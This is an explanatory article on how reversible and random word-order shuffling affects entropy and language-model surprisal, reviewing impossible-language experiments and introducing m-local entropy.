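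| Sentence | Probability | Surprisal left to right (bits) | Surprisal right to left (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 1/2 | 0.415 + 0.585 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| red bus | 1/4 | 0.415 + 1.585 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| old bus | 1/4 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.811 + 0.689 | 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |

From left to right, the first word is usually "red" and has an average surprisal of 0.811 bits. From right to left, the first word to predict is "car" or "bus" with equal probability, so its surprisal is 1 bit, but the other word is then easier to predict. The order changes how the surprisal is divided between the two words but not the total.

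*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that endless text has the same entropy rate forward and backward. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) still found a small but consistent difference in surprisal between models that predict the next token and models that predict the previous one. Since the entropies are equal, such a difference must come from the models.

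### Random and deterministic shuffling

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on English text shuffled either reversibly or irreversibly. In their random version, every sentence gets a new order, and nobody can recover the original. In their deterministic version, all sentences with the same number of tokens share one fixed order, so anyone who has the list of orders can undo the shuffling.

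How much entropy does random shuffling add? Let X be a sentence of n words, π the random order and Y the shuffled sentence. All n! orders are equally likely, whatever the sentence, so X and π together have an entropy of H(X) + log₂(n!). Anyone who has Y and π can work out X, and anyone who has X and π can work out Y, so Y and π together have the same entropy. Subtracting the uncertainty about π that remains after seeing Y gives the entropy of the shuffled sentence:

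H(Y) = H(X) + log₂(n!) − H(π | Y)

For 20 words, log₂(n!) is about 61 bits, or 3 bits per word. The entropy rises by the full amount only if a reader could, in principle, always restore the original order. At the other extreme, a shuffled record of coin tosses contains no information about how it was shuffled, so the last term cancels log₂(n!) and the entropy does not rise.

Sentences lie in between. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The earth revolves around the sun", which has the same words as "The sun revolves around the earth". Suppose a source emits only these two sentences, equally often, so its entropy is 1 bit. Shuffling the six words at random picks one of 720 orders, which adds 9.5 bits. We then subtract the 2 bits that can't be recovered from the shuffled sentence, one because the two occurrences of "the" are interchangeable and one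 because either sentence could have been the original. Shuffling therefore raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1 + 9.5 − 2 = 8.5 bits, and a reader can no longer tell which body goes around the other.

Rearranging the words of both sentences in the same fixed order leaves the entropy at 1 bit. For example, the sentences might become "sun the around earth revolves the" and "earth the around sun revolves the". The first word is equally likely to be "sun" or "earth", and it determines every later word.

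Kallini and colleagues found the highest perplexity on the randomly shuffled text and concluded that GPT-2 learns shuffling patterns better when they are deterministic. Someya and colleagues cite the random shuffle as a case in which cross-entropy can mislead, because the text itself has more entropy. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that random shuffling leaves no structure to learn. This is slightly overstated, since a sentence containing "earth" is still more likely than most to contain "sun". But random shuffling does leave no word order to learn, and a model's cross-entropy could equal the entropy of the shuffled text while its perplexity remained much higher than on English.

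Testing better models gives a rough check, because learning cannot remove ΔH. Jia and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Converted from perplexity, the penalty for random shuffling rose from 0.42 bits per token in the smallest model to 0.48 in the largest. The penalty for a fixed order hardly changed up to 7 billion parameters, then fell from 0.29 to 0.23 bits. This is consistent with most of the random-shuffling penalty being entropy, but it is weak evidence about learning, because the models had already been trained on trillions of tokens in ordinary word order before Jia and colleagues trained them on the shuffled text.

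An experiment can also add some randomness if it adds the same amount to both versions. Kallini and colleagues do this in one group of their languages, where they insert a marker at a random place in each sentence and reverse the words after it. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the marker has 21 possible places, which adds about 4.4 bits of entropy. They put the marker at the same places in the unreversed control text, so the 4.4 bits cancel in the comparison.

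### The cost of describing the map

Deterministic shuffling is not quite free, because the learner does not start out knowing the permutations. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the relevant rule for Kolmogorov complexity:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

A rewritten text is at most as complex as the original plus a description of the rewriting. Mayer Martins and colleagues choose one permutation for each sentence length up to 80 words. Specifying an order for n words takes at most log₂(n!) bits, which sums to about 13,800 bits, or 1.7 kilobytes, for n from 1 to 80. Spread over 650,000 training sentences, that is 0.02 bits per sentence and, for English, less than a thousandth of a bit per token.

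An ideal learner that isn't given the permutations could start by treating every possible list of them as equally likely and average the lists' predictions. Its total surprisal would exceed that of a learner given the right list by at most the same 13,800 bits, however long the text. Most of this excess comes at the beginning, and once the learner has identified the permutations, new sentences add nothing to it.

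*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for a different kind of scrambling, in which a hidden permutation renames the symbols, as in a simple cipher. The predictor infers the renaming from the text, and its predictions converge on those of a predictor given the language from the start. A 26-letter alphabet has 26! renamings, so not knowing the renaming adds at most about 88 bits to the text's total surprisal.

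Real networks learn much less efficiently than these ideal predictors. The order for 80-word sentences alone can take 395 bits to specify, and only sentences of exactly 80 words provide direct evidence of it. A transformer may see too few of these sentences to learn the order, even though they contain enough information to determine it. This would raise the transformer's excess surprisal without changing the entropy.

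In a related criticism, Bowers and Mitchell describe deterministic shuffling as a different random language for each sentence length, and they find it unsurprising that many such languages are harder to learn than one. They are right that the model has more to learn. The extra orders add very little to the length of a description of the language, but they divide the training sentences into up to 80 groups, each with its own order. Some of the extra surprisal could therefore come from the number of orders rather than the irregularity of any one of them. Kallini and colleagues point to an effect that would lower surprisal. If a few sentence lengths are very common, words with similar functions will often land in the same positions, which makes them easier to predict.

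### What if the model doesn't know the sentence length?

Mayer Martins and colleagues raise another objection to their own design. The permutation depends on the length of the sentence, which a model that reads from left to right does not know until the sentence ends. The model therefore can't be sure which permutation applies while it is predicting the words, and this might raise the surprisal of even a perfect model.

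It could not. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for every possible length, updates these probabilities after each word, and averages over them:

P(next word | words so far) = Σₙ P(length n | words so far) × P(next word | words so far, length n)

These are the true conditional probabilities of the shuffled text. By the chain rule, their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole sentence, which is the same as before the shuffling. The length was uncertain in the original text too, and shuffling only changes where in the sentence that uncertainty is resolved.

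Suppose a source emits "dogs bark" and "dogs bark loudly" equally often. In the original order, the first two words are certain, and the sentence is then equally likely to end or continue with "loudly". Now suppose the fixed orders turn the sentences into "bark dogs" and "loudly dogs bark". The first word is equally likely to be "bark" or "loudly", and it determines everything after it, including where the sentence ends. The total surprisal of each sentence is 1 bit in either version.

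Predictors with limited memory can still do worse. If a predictor uses only the last two or three words, its context may no longer include the word that revealed the length, and may not indicate the current position in the sentence. The average uncertainty given such a short context is the m-local entropy, which reordering does change. A model with a long memory can also lack this information if the sentence began before its context. Mayer Martins and colleagues use models with a context of at most 512 tokens and score the text in blocks that do not overlap.

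A model that sees the whole sentence so far can still do worse on the shuffled text if it is too small or has had too little training. In ordinary English, it can usually predict the next word well without estimating the sentence's length. In the shuffled text, it has to infer the length from the words so far, consider as many as 80 possible orders, and work out what each implies for the next word. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that left-to-right prediction may explain the general sensitivity to word order in their experiment. Any such loss is part of ΔD, so learning can still be separated from entropy. But part of the penalty may come from this hidden dependence on length, which affects how the penalty should be interpreted.

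Luo and colleagues cut 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers into sequences that all fill the model's 1,024-token window, so their length is never uncertain. They applied a single permutation to every sequence. The permutation takes under 9,000 bits to describe, and that one description covers nearly a million training sequences. The permuted text still gave clearly higher perplexities than the same text read forward or backward, so a shuffling penalty can occur without uncertainty about length. We can't infer from this how much that uncertainty contributes when someone shuffles single sentences, because permuting a whole window moves related words much farther apart.

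A more direct test would put each sentence's word count at its start, in both the original and the shuffled version. The sentence determines its length, so this would add no entropy. If the shuffling penalty shrank, the reduction would show how much the model had been losing by not knowing the length.

### What a fair experiment requires

The rewriting must be reversible for every string in the corpus. Researchers can check this by running the inverse and comparing the result with the original. They must apply any step that discards or adds information, such as removing punctuation or inserting random markers, to both versions in the same way.

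Reversibility is too weak a condition unless the map also has a short description. A table could list a separate, randomly chosen order for every possible sentence. Anyone with the table could undo the shuffling, so the map is reversible and the global entropy, given the table, is unchanged. To a learner without the table, the result would look like random shuffling. For 650,000 different sentences of 20 words, the relevant part of the table would take up to 40 million bits, compared with 13,800 for one order per length. That part would not help with a new sentence, whose order the learner had never seen. Even a short description does not guarantee an easy task, since some maps, like those used in cryptography, can be described briefly but take an enormous amount of computation to undo.

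Both versions must have the same number of tokens, and the score must include all of them. Luo and colleagues found that some earlier comparisons of forward and backward text didn't meet these conditions. Some studies, including that of Kallini and colleagues, left out the token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, a model never has to predict the first word it reads, so the score omits the text's first word for a forward model and its last word for a backward model. In the example of the red cars and old buses above, an ideal model would then score 0.69 bits per sentence from left to right and 0.5 from right to left, though the totals with every word included are equal. The error matters less in long texts, where one token is a small part of the total. Other studies trained a new tokenizer on the reversed text, so the two versions were split into different tokens.

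The two models also need equal data and equal training. Luo and colleagues gave all their models the same sequences in the same order, changing only the arrangement of tokens within each sequence. The rule for when to stop training also matters. On Korean web text, Shin and Kim's models reached their lowest loss, about 7.1 bits per token, after four or five passes through the data. By the end of training, at about 22 passes, the loss had risen by about 3.5 bits, although the entropy of the text had not changed. Two versions of a text could therefore differ greatly in surprisal only because one model started to overfit sooner.

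Finally, researchers need to repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 0.83 for English and 1.81 for reversed English, but from only one run each, which the paper notes rules out formal statistical inference. Most other experiments find that reversal makes little difference, so researchers should repeat the runs and check the setup when they see a gap this large. Kallini and colleagues and Mayer Martins and colleagues each used five seeds per language, and Luo and colleagues used three. Results can also vary by chance with the choice of permutation, because one random order may keep more neighboring words together than another. Someya and colleagues accounted for both sources of variation by drawing 20 sets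 of permutations for each kind of random reordering and training each network with five seeds.

If an experiment meets these conditions, the difference in surprisal is a difference in excess surprisal, apart from sampling error and the tiny number of bits needed to describe the map. It reflects a change in how accessible the structure is to this kind of model, with this amount of data and training, rather than a loss of structure. The shuffled text holds as much information as before, and anyone with the permutations could restore the original and score it with the original model. The two versions might be equally easy for a learner with a different design. Since the model also has some unknown excess surprisal on the original text, a difference of zero could mean that it learned both versions perfectly or equally badly.

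## What happens to surprisal when word order is changed but entropy is not?

Surprisal rises when a fixed rule scrambles the words of each sentence, but barely changes when the rule reverses their order. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute in linguistics over whether language models share the limits of human learners.

### The impossible-languages dispute

Noam Chomsky and many other linguists hold that children are born with constraints on the kinds of grammar they can acquire. If so, some conceivable languages are *impossible languages*, which no child could acquire in the normal way. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it makes little sense to say humans are hardwired to learn certain things without also saying they are hardwired not to learn others. The usual examples of impossible languages have rules that count words, such as one that always makes "not" the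 fourth word of a sentence.

In a 2023 essay in the New York Times, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. On this view, the models' success with English is no evidence of how people learn it. Kallini and colleagues found that Chomsky and his allies cited only one experiment for this claim, a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. In that study, an older type of neural network learned to make verbs agree with their subjects even in reversed sentences.

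Kallini and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-2 small, a transformer with a little over 100 million parameters. Their text was BabyLM, about 100 million words of English chosen to approximate what a child hears. They rewrote it in a dozen or so ways, trained new models from scratch on each version for 3,000 steps (10 to 12 passes through the data), and measured perplexity on 10,000 held-out sentences rewritten by the same rule. The rules fall into three families:

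- *Shuffles* reorder the tokens of a sentence. Besides the random shuffle and the deterministic one, with its fixed order for each sentence length, some rules shuffle only within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens, or move all the even-numbered tokens to the front.
- *Reversals* insert a marker at a random place, then reverse either the tokens after it or the whole sentence.
- *Hops* replace the ending of a verb such as "cleans" with a marker for singular or plural. The control version puts the marker right after the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf"), and the others put it four tokens or four words later ("He clean his very messy bookshelf S").

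Only the random shuffle has higher entropy than its control. The reversals contain randomly placed markers, but so does their control text. We can therefore set the random shuffle aside and compare the rest.

Among those, the fixed whole-sentence orders were the hardest to learn. Perplexity fell as the shuffling window shrank. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training, and the 3-token window and the even-odd rule came closest to it. The reversed versions were much closer to their control, and the hop versions hardly differed from theirs. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2 on a tenth as many words, a fixed whole-sentence order added 0.66 bits per token and a full reversal added 0.02.

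An average over all tokens can hide a large effect on a few of them, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the hop markers alone. It was lowest when the marker followed the verb directly, higher when the rule counted four tokens, and highest when it counted four words. They also copied internal activations from a sentence with a plural subject into the same sentence with a singular one, to find where the model represented grammatical number. All the models handled the task similarly, but the control model was nearly perfect by about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. GPT-2 can evidently learn a rule that counts to four, but less readily than one that puts the marker next to the verb. This contradicts the claim of equal ease, but it does not show that counting rules are impossible for the model. The advantage of counting tokens over counting words has no obvious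 human counterpart, since people don't hear language in tokens.

### Ten languages and a scale of disorder

The GPT-2 experiment covered only English, and it shuffled tokens, so the three pieces of "bookshelf" (*books*, *he* and *lf*) could end up far apart. It also had no common scale for comparing how much disorder each shuffle introduced. Mayer Martins and colleagues moved whole words in ten languages and controlled the amount of disorder with a single number.

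The text comes from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament speeches with translations. Linguists usually class five of the ten languages (English, Danish, Swedish, French and Portuguese) as having fixed word order, and the other five (Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish) as having relatively free word order. In the Czech sentence *Robot maluje kočku*, "the robot paints the cat", the ending of *kočku* marks the cat as the thing painted. All six orders of the three words are acceptable and mean much the same.

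To choose a new order π for each sentence length, they draw from the Mallows model, a probability distribution over orderings:

P(π) = e^(−θ·d(π)) / Z(θ)

Here d(π) is the smallest number of swaps between neighboring words that restores the original order. Z(θ) is the sum of e^(−θ·d) over all possible orders, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The order parameter θ sets how strongly the draw favors the original order. When θ is large and positive, nearly all the probability falls on the original order. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely. When θ is large and negative, the draw almost always gives the exact reverse, which is the most swaps away from the original.

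For the five words "the robot paints the cat" at θ = 1, each extra swap multiplies an order's probability by 1/e, or about 0.37. The original order has a probability of 0.20, "robot the paints cat the" (two swaps) has 0.027, and the full reversal (ten swaps) has about 0.000009. At θ = 0, each of the 120 orders has a probability of 0.008. For a 20-word sentence, a sampled order is on average about 10 swaps from the original at θ = 1 and 95 at θ = 0, out of a maximum of 190.

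Using the same order for every sentence of a given length keeps the entropy practically constant, but it also limits what the experiment can show about free word order. Czech speakers can choose among several orders, and any choice that the context doesn't settle adds entropy. The shuffling involves no such choice, because even at θ = 0 every 20-word sentence is rearranged in the same way. Mayer Martins and colleagues describe their results as robustness to free word order, but they measured robustness to unusual word orders that are fixed for each sentence length.

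They trained 1,400 small transformers from scratch, one for each combination of ten languages, 28 values of θ and five seeds. Each had 50.5 million parameters and trained for 1,000 steps. Based on their settings, that is about 33 million tokens, or roughly two passes through the text.

In every language, surprisal rose as the order became less regular, and the rise was greatest around θ = 0. Variants near the reversed order had almost the same surprisal as equally disordered variants near the original order. The median gap between such pairs was 0.096 per token, about 6% of the increase in surprisal for fully irregular order. The variants near the reversed order had the lower surprisal, and the difference was consistent enough across languages to be statistically significant (p = 0.0098).

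Based on these figures, the penalty for irregular order is about 1.6 per token. That is more than twice the penalty Jia and colleagues found with GPT-2, whether the unit is bits or nats. One likely reason is that Europarl's English sentences average 24 words, compared with about ten in BabyLM, so the models had longer orders to learn. The brief training probably also added to the penalty.

The five free-order languages were no more robust as a group than the five fixed-order ones (p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that the groups are alike, because a test on so few languages can detect only a near-complete separation. It reaches p < 0.05 only if at most two of the 25 pairs of one free-order and one fixed-order language go against the trend. Mayer Martins and colleagues did find that the extremes differed in robustness, with French and Portuguese at one end and Finnish and Estonian at the other.

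Applying the fully irregular shuffle to subwords, the pieces into which the tokenizer splits words, raised surprisal more than applying it to whole words, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages. Finnish averages 1.43 subwords per word, compared with 1.11 in English, so shuffling subwords breaks up more of its words. The second piece of a word is usually easy to predict right after the first and much harder to predict several tokens later. Some of the penalty that Kallini and colleagues found may therefore come from breaking words apart rather than from changing their order.

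### Does vocabulary explain the differences between languages?

If the distinction between free and fixed word order doesn't explain why shuffling affects some languages less, the structure of their vocabulary might, as Mayer Martins and colleagues propose. The 100 most frequent words make up 55% of the English text but only 34% of the Finnish. The English text contains about 71,000 different words and the Finnish about 363,000. The researchers combined nine such statistics, including average sentence length, average word length and subwords per word, to predict surprisal.

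The nine statistics are strongly correlated, so the researchers used partial least squares regression, which first condensed them into two combined scores. They fitted the model to nine languages, predicted the surprisal of the tenth at all 28 values of θ, and repeated this for each language. The predictions explained 97% of the variance overall and at least 93% for every left-out language.

That number is much less impressive than it looks, as the paper's own appendix shows. The curves for all ten languages have the same shape, low at both ends and high in the middle. Anyone who knows the average curve can therefore predict most of the variation without knowing anything about the language. A fairer test looks at each value of θ separately, so that only differences between languages remain:

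| Predictor | R² over all points | Average R² at a single θ |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Free or fixed word order | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Nine vocabulary statistics | 0.97 | 0.79 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the average. Characters per token doesn't help tell the languages apart, yet it still reaches an R² of 0.85 over all points. The real advantage of the vocabulary statistics over a simple free/fixed label is the difference between 0.79 and 0.65.

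Ten languages are too few to establish even that advantage. Many of them are close relatives, so the model is fitted to French before it predicts Portuguese, and to Finnish before it predicts Estonian. Every fixed-order language in the sample is Romance or Germanic, and every free-order one is Baltic, Slavic or Uralic, so anything that distinguishes these families would look like a good predictor. The researchers also chose the vocabulary statistics after seeing that they separated the two groups. Europarl contains 11 more languages, and predicting those without refitting the model would be a stronger test.

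A more basic problem is that the regression predicts total surprisal, not the penalty for shuffling. Shuffling keeps entropy constant within a language, but entropy can still differ between languages. The speeches are translations of one another, yet a sentence averages 28 tokens in French and 22 in Estonian. If the translations contain about the same information, each Estonian token must contain more on average, and even a perfect model would have higher surprisal per token on Estonian. The vocabulary statistics may be predicting this difference in entropy instead of the penalty for shuffling. Running the same regression on the penalty alone would help separate the two.

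The result depends on the tokenizer. In another 600 models, Mayer Martins and colleagues varied the vocabulary from 258 tokens, which amounts to spelling text out byte by byte, to 64,000. On text in its original order, surprisal separated the free- and fixed-order languages only above 8,000 tokens. As the vocabulary grew, the penalty for irregular order leveled off or fell in the fixed-order languages and kept rising in the free-order ones, so the languages converged. The difference in robustness between languages therefore depends partly on vocabulary size, which has nothing to do with word order. Vocabulary size also changes the model, since each added token needs its own 384 parameters in the input layer. At 64,000 tokens that layer has about 25 million parameters, four times as many as at 16,000, and the rarest tokens appear too seldom in training to be learned well.

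### Why do similar experiments disagree?

Two other groups extended the work on GPT-2 to more languages. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 mostly learns natural languages better than their scrambled versions. But *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) found no consistent advantage for the natural languages.

| | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues | Mayer Martins and colleagues |
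|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Training text per language | About 10 million words (in English) of translated text | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia | 650,000 sentences of parliamentary speeches |
| Units moved | Subwords | Whole words | Whole words |
| Runs per version | 3 | Apparently 1 | 5 |
| Effect of irregular order | Harder in all 12 languages | Little or none in most comparisons | Harder in all 10 languages |

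Yang and colleagues used only reversible rewritings, so their comparisons within a language keep entropy constant. In 11 of the 12 languages, the natural version had lower average perplexity than every altered version at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighboring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). In some languages, including French and Portuguese, the gaps shrank or lost statistical significance later in training, so part of the increase in perplexity there may be temporary and due to delayed learning.

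Ziv and colleagues compared a natural language with an altered version of it in 54 pairs. The natural version was easier in 28 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.89). Their alterations also preserve entropy relative to the controls, so entropy can't explain why their result differs.

The result depends partly on which changes they tested. They count each pair as a win or a loss regardless of the size of the difference, so a total that combines mild and severe changes can be evenly split although the severe ones do harm. Several of their six changes are mild. One only swaps the first and third words of a sentence, and another reverses the sentence, which other studies also find makes little difference. For each of these two changes, the natural version won in only two of nine languages. It won in eight of nine when each word was swapped with its neighbor, which disrupts the order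 throughout the sentence.

Their measure also gives a lot of weight to the start of training, because it averages the difference in perplexity, rather than in its logarithm, over the whole learning curve. A gap of 0.1 bits is about 70 points when perplexity is 1,000 but only 7 when it is 100, so a brief early lead for one version can outweigh a lasting lead for the other.

Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained their models on much less text than Kallini and colleagues did. Both groups report 3,000 steps of 512 sequences, but a run took Kallini and colleagues about 24 hours and Ziv and colleagues about one. The graphics cards are unlikely to explain such a gap, so Ziv and colleagues probably used much shorter sequences. A model that has learned little beyond word frequencies gets nearly the same score on any word order. If their models were at this stage, the learning curves would coincide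 regardless of how learnable each order was. Their total of 81 hours for 81 sets of training data also implies a single run for each, so chance could have decided the results for the close pairs.

Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenizer, training settings and amount of data differ from those of earlier work, and that these choices could reverse the result, but they argue that the effect shouldn't be so fragile if ease of learning explained which languages exist. This is a fair objection to using GPT-2 to explain human languages, but a weaker one to the finding that irregular order raises a model's surprisal, because learnability always depends on the amount and kind of training. Their tokenizer, which keeps words whole, can't fully explain the difference from earlier results, since Mayer Martins and colleagues also moved whole words and found a large penalty in every language.

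Both groups also tested whether GPT-2 separates all natural languages from all altered ones, and found that it does not. Yang and colleagues found higher perplexity on ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on English shuffled in three-token windows. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied far more between languages than among versions of the same language. But different languages have different entropies per token. Ordinary Russian could have higher perplexity than shuffled English even if the model had learned Russian perfectly, so these comparisons are weak evidence about learnability.

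Yang and colleagues encountered the entropy problem in a test of noun phrases such as "the three interesting books". They made five versions of text in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese, each with all such phrases in a single standard order. Two of the five orders occur in no known language. All five versions had lower perplexity than the natural text, including the one with the order that is already normal in English. The researchers suggest that standardizing removed exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". The rewriting also merged different phrasings into one, so it was irreversible and probably lowered the entropy. Comparing the five versions with one another is fairer, because their entropies should be nearly equal. Perplexity did not differ significantly between the orders found in known languages and those found in none.

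### Do larger models learn any order?

Jia and colleagues argue that the whole dispute rests on models that are too small. They trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on the rewritten BabyLM text and concluded that large models master impossible languages. The table gives the penalty for each rewriting in bits per token, converted from their perplexities:

| Rewriting | Entropy compared with control | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
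|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Higher | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Fixed order for each length | Same | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Even-numbered tokens first | Same | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Marker four words after the verb | Same | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Partial reversal | Same | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Full reversal | Same | 0.02 | −0.01 | not reported |

Jia and colleagues don't discuss entropy as a control, but most of their comparisons are sound because they borrowed the rewritings and control texts of Kallini and colleagues. They attribute the difficulty of the random shuffle to a lack of "semantic coherence", and they rate a language's meaning as complete if its rewriting can be undone. The rewritings that can be undone are the same ones that preserve entropy. The random shuffle can't be undone and raises entropy, which would explain its persistent penalty without any appeal to meaning.

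The models can fairly be said to "master" the reversals and marker rules, but not the fixed whole-sentence orders. Even the largest Qwen model had 17% higher perplexity on those orders than on ordinary English.

We also can't attribute the shrinking penalties to size alone. The Llama and Qwen models had already learned English in earlier training, so they mainly had to learn how it had been rearranged, while a model trained from scratch has to learn English from the rearranged text. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train large and small models from scratch on the same shuffled text.

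Some of the scores are also hard to explain. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters reached a perplexity of 2.71 on ordinary English, far better than the 4.40 of a Llama model six times its size. This suggests that the two families were trained or scored differently, so only comparisons within a family are safe. Llama also predicted fully reversed text as well as ordinary text, although nearly all its earlier training was on text in the usual order.

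Jia and colleagues also report that a modified training algorithm lowered perplexity on the altered languages by 3 to 5%, and that some of these then scored better than natural English. But the model for natural English was trained with the ordinary algorithm, so the advantage may come from the algorithm rather than the language.

If these results hold, the penalty for the same shuffled text depends on the model and what it has already learned, so learnability is not a property of the text alone.

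### Are these the right impossible languages?

Some critics accept the measurements but say the experiments compare the wrong languages. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, makes this case against the marker experiment, the test closest to what linguists claim.

Hunter's argument starts from how English forms questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", and "The dog in the corner will bark" becomes "Will the dog in the corner bark?" The word that moves is third in one sentence and sixth in the other. No rule about word positions picks it out every time, but a rule about constituents (groups of words that act as a unit, such as "the dog in the corner") does. Many words in natural languages depend on distant words, and according to Hunter the rules for these links refer to constituents, never to counts.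 Testing whether a model has the same preference requires comparing two rules that both link distant words, one based on counting and the other on constituents.

Kallini and colleagues compared a marker four words after the verb with a marker right next to it. The two versions differ in distance as well as in counting, so the model may simply have found it harder to link words that are further apart. Hunter proposes placing the marker after the verb's object instead:

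| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Four words after the verb | He clean the bookshelf with glee S |
| After the object | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |

This would be a better test, but it wouldn't be simple to build because linguists disagree about what counts as the object in some constructions. Hunter also considers keeping the original control and counting four words from where "will" would stand. The marker would then always follow a verb in the control but could follow any kind of word in the other version, so the control might be easier for a reason unrelated to constituents.

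Equal entropy does not answer Hunter's objection, because it ensures that a difference in surprisal comes from the model but not that it comes from the feature the experimenter had in mind. Hunter does not predict how the better test would turn out. Kallini and Potts (2025), two of the original researchers, take up Hunter's proposed pairs in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* and ask what class of models could capture the difference.

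Bowers and Mitchell go further and argue that the experiments support Chomsky. In their view, the languages that are hard for models to learn are merely random or more complex, and the real evidence is that models easily learn others, such as partly reversed English. They add that poor results on some languages were inevitable, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that a learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. They therefore treat the failures as uninformative and count each success with an impossible language against the models as theories of human learning.

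The theorems guarantee that every learner has some weakness, but they don't identify it. Experiments found that transformers learn a fixed scrambled order less easily than English, which is a fact about transformers that doesn't follow from the theorems. But Bowers and Mitchell are right that this is very different from the human pattern. If no child could acquire reversed English and GPT-2 learns it almost as well as the original, then whatever makes some orders easier for GPT-2 to learn is not the constraint that Chomsky proposed.

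Kallini and Potts accept that mismatches of this kind exist and treat them as useful. They propose a cycle in which researchers train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, work out which biases explain the results, and then change the models to fit the human pattern better. For example, transformers have almost perfect memory for the words in their context, and weakening that memory might make them learn more like people. They also question whether any language is simply learnable or unlearnable, and prefer to treat learning as a matter of degree.

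The two sides agree more about the models than about what the models imply for humans. Both accept that transformers have trouble with fixed scrambled word orders but little trouble with reversed ones. According to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), the hardest languages in this line of work are those that disrupt the statistical relations between nearby words, which suggests that the models learn best when words that help predict one another are close together.

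## Why are some texts of equal entropy harder to learn?

The leading explanation is that neural networks learn a text more easily when the few preceding symbols are enough to predict the next one, as is largely true of natural text. According to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), knowing one symbol removes about 2 bits of uncertainty about the symbol right after it, but only 0.1 to 0.5 bits about a symbol 512 places later. A fixed shuffle puts more distance between words that predict each other.

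Someya and colleagues turned this explanation into something they could measure, which they call m-local entropy.

### m-local entropy

The m-local entropy of a source is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the preceding m − 1 symbols:

H_m = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log₂ P(y | c)

Here c runs over all sequences of m − 1 symbols, P(c) is the relative frequency of c among such sequences in the source's strings, and y is the next symbol or the end token. Shannon used essentially the same quantity to define the entropy rate, but he let the context grow without limit, while Someya and colleagues keep it short.

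A reversible map preserves the probabilities of whole strings, and therefore the global entropy. But reordering the symbols can change the m-local entropy, because that depends on which symbols fall within the same short window.

Suppose a source emits strings of four symbols, each A or B. The first is equally likely to be either, and every later symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9. The first symbol has an entropy of 1 bit and each of the others adds 0.469 bits, for a total of 2.41. Now swap the middle two symbols of every string, so that AABB becomes ABAB. The total entropy is still 2.41 bits, and a predictor that uses all the earlier symbols can still reach it. But a predictor that knows its position and sees only the previous symbol now needs 2.83 bits:

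| Symbol predicted | Original order, previous symbol only (bits) | Swapped order, all earlier symbols (bits) | Swapped order, previous symbol only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.469 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Third | 0.469 | 0.258 | 0.469 |
| Fourth | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.680 |
| Total | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.83 |

After the swap, the symbol in second place is one that was originally two steps from the first. Symbols two steps apart differ with probability 0.18 instead of 0.1, which raises the uncertainty about the second symbol to 0.680 bits. With full context, lower uncertainty about the third symbol offsets this increase, because the context includes that symbol's original neighbors on both sides. A predictor with only one symbol of context can't offset the increase, because it has just one of those neighbors.

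The m-local entropy pools all positions, so it describes a predictor that has no access to its position in the string. The swap raises the 2-local entropy of this source from 0.47 to 0.62 bits, excluding the first symbol and the end token.

Reversing the strings would change nothing, because the chain also repeats with probability 0.9 when read backward. More generally, reversal keeps the same symbols together in every window, so it can alter m-local entropy only through effects at the ends of strings. This fits the finding that models learn reversed English almost as easily as the original.

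Transformers can see all the earlier symbols, but a text is still harder for them to learn when short contexts predict it poorly, probably in part because longer contexts take more data to learn. A learner that estimates probabilities by counting, and uses only as many preceding symbols as necessary, needs 7 estimates in the original order, one for the first symbol and two for each of the others (one after A and one after B). In the swapped order it needs 11, because the third and fourth symbols each require an estimate for each of the four combinations of the two preceding symbols. After n strings, its excess surprisal is roughly 5/n bits per string in the original order and 8/n in the swapped order.

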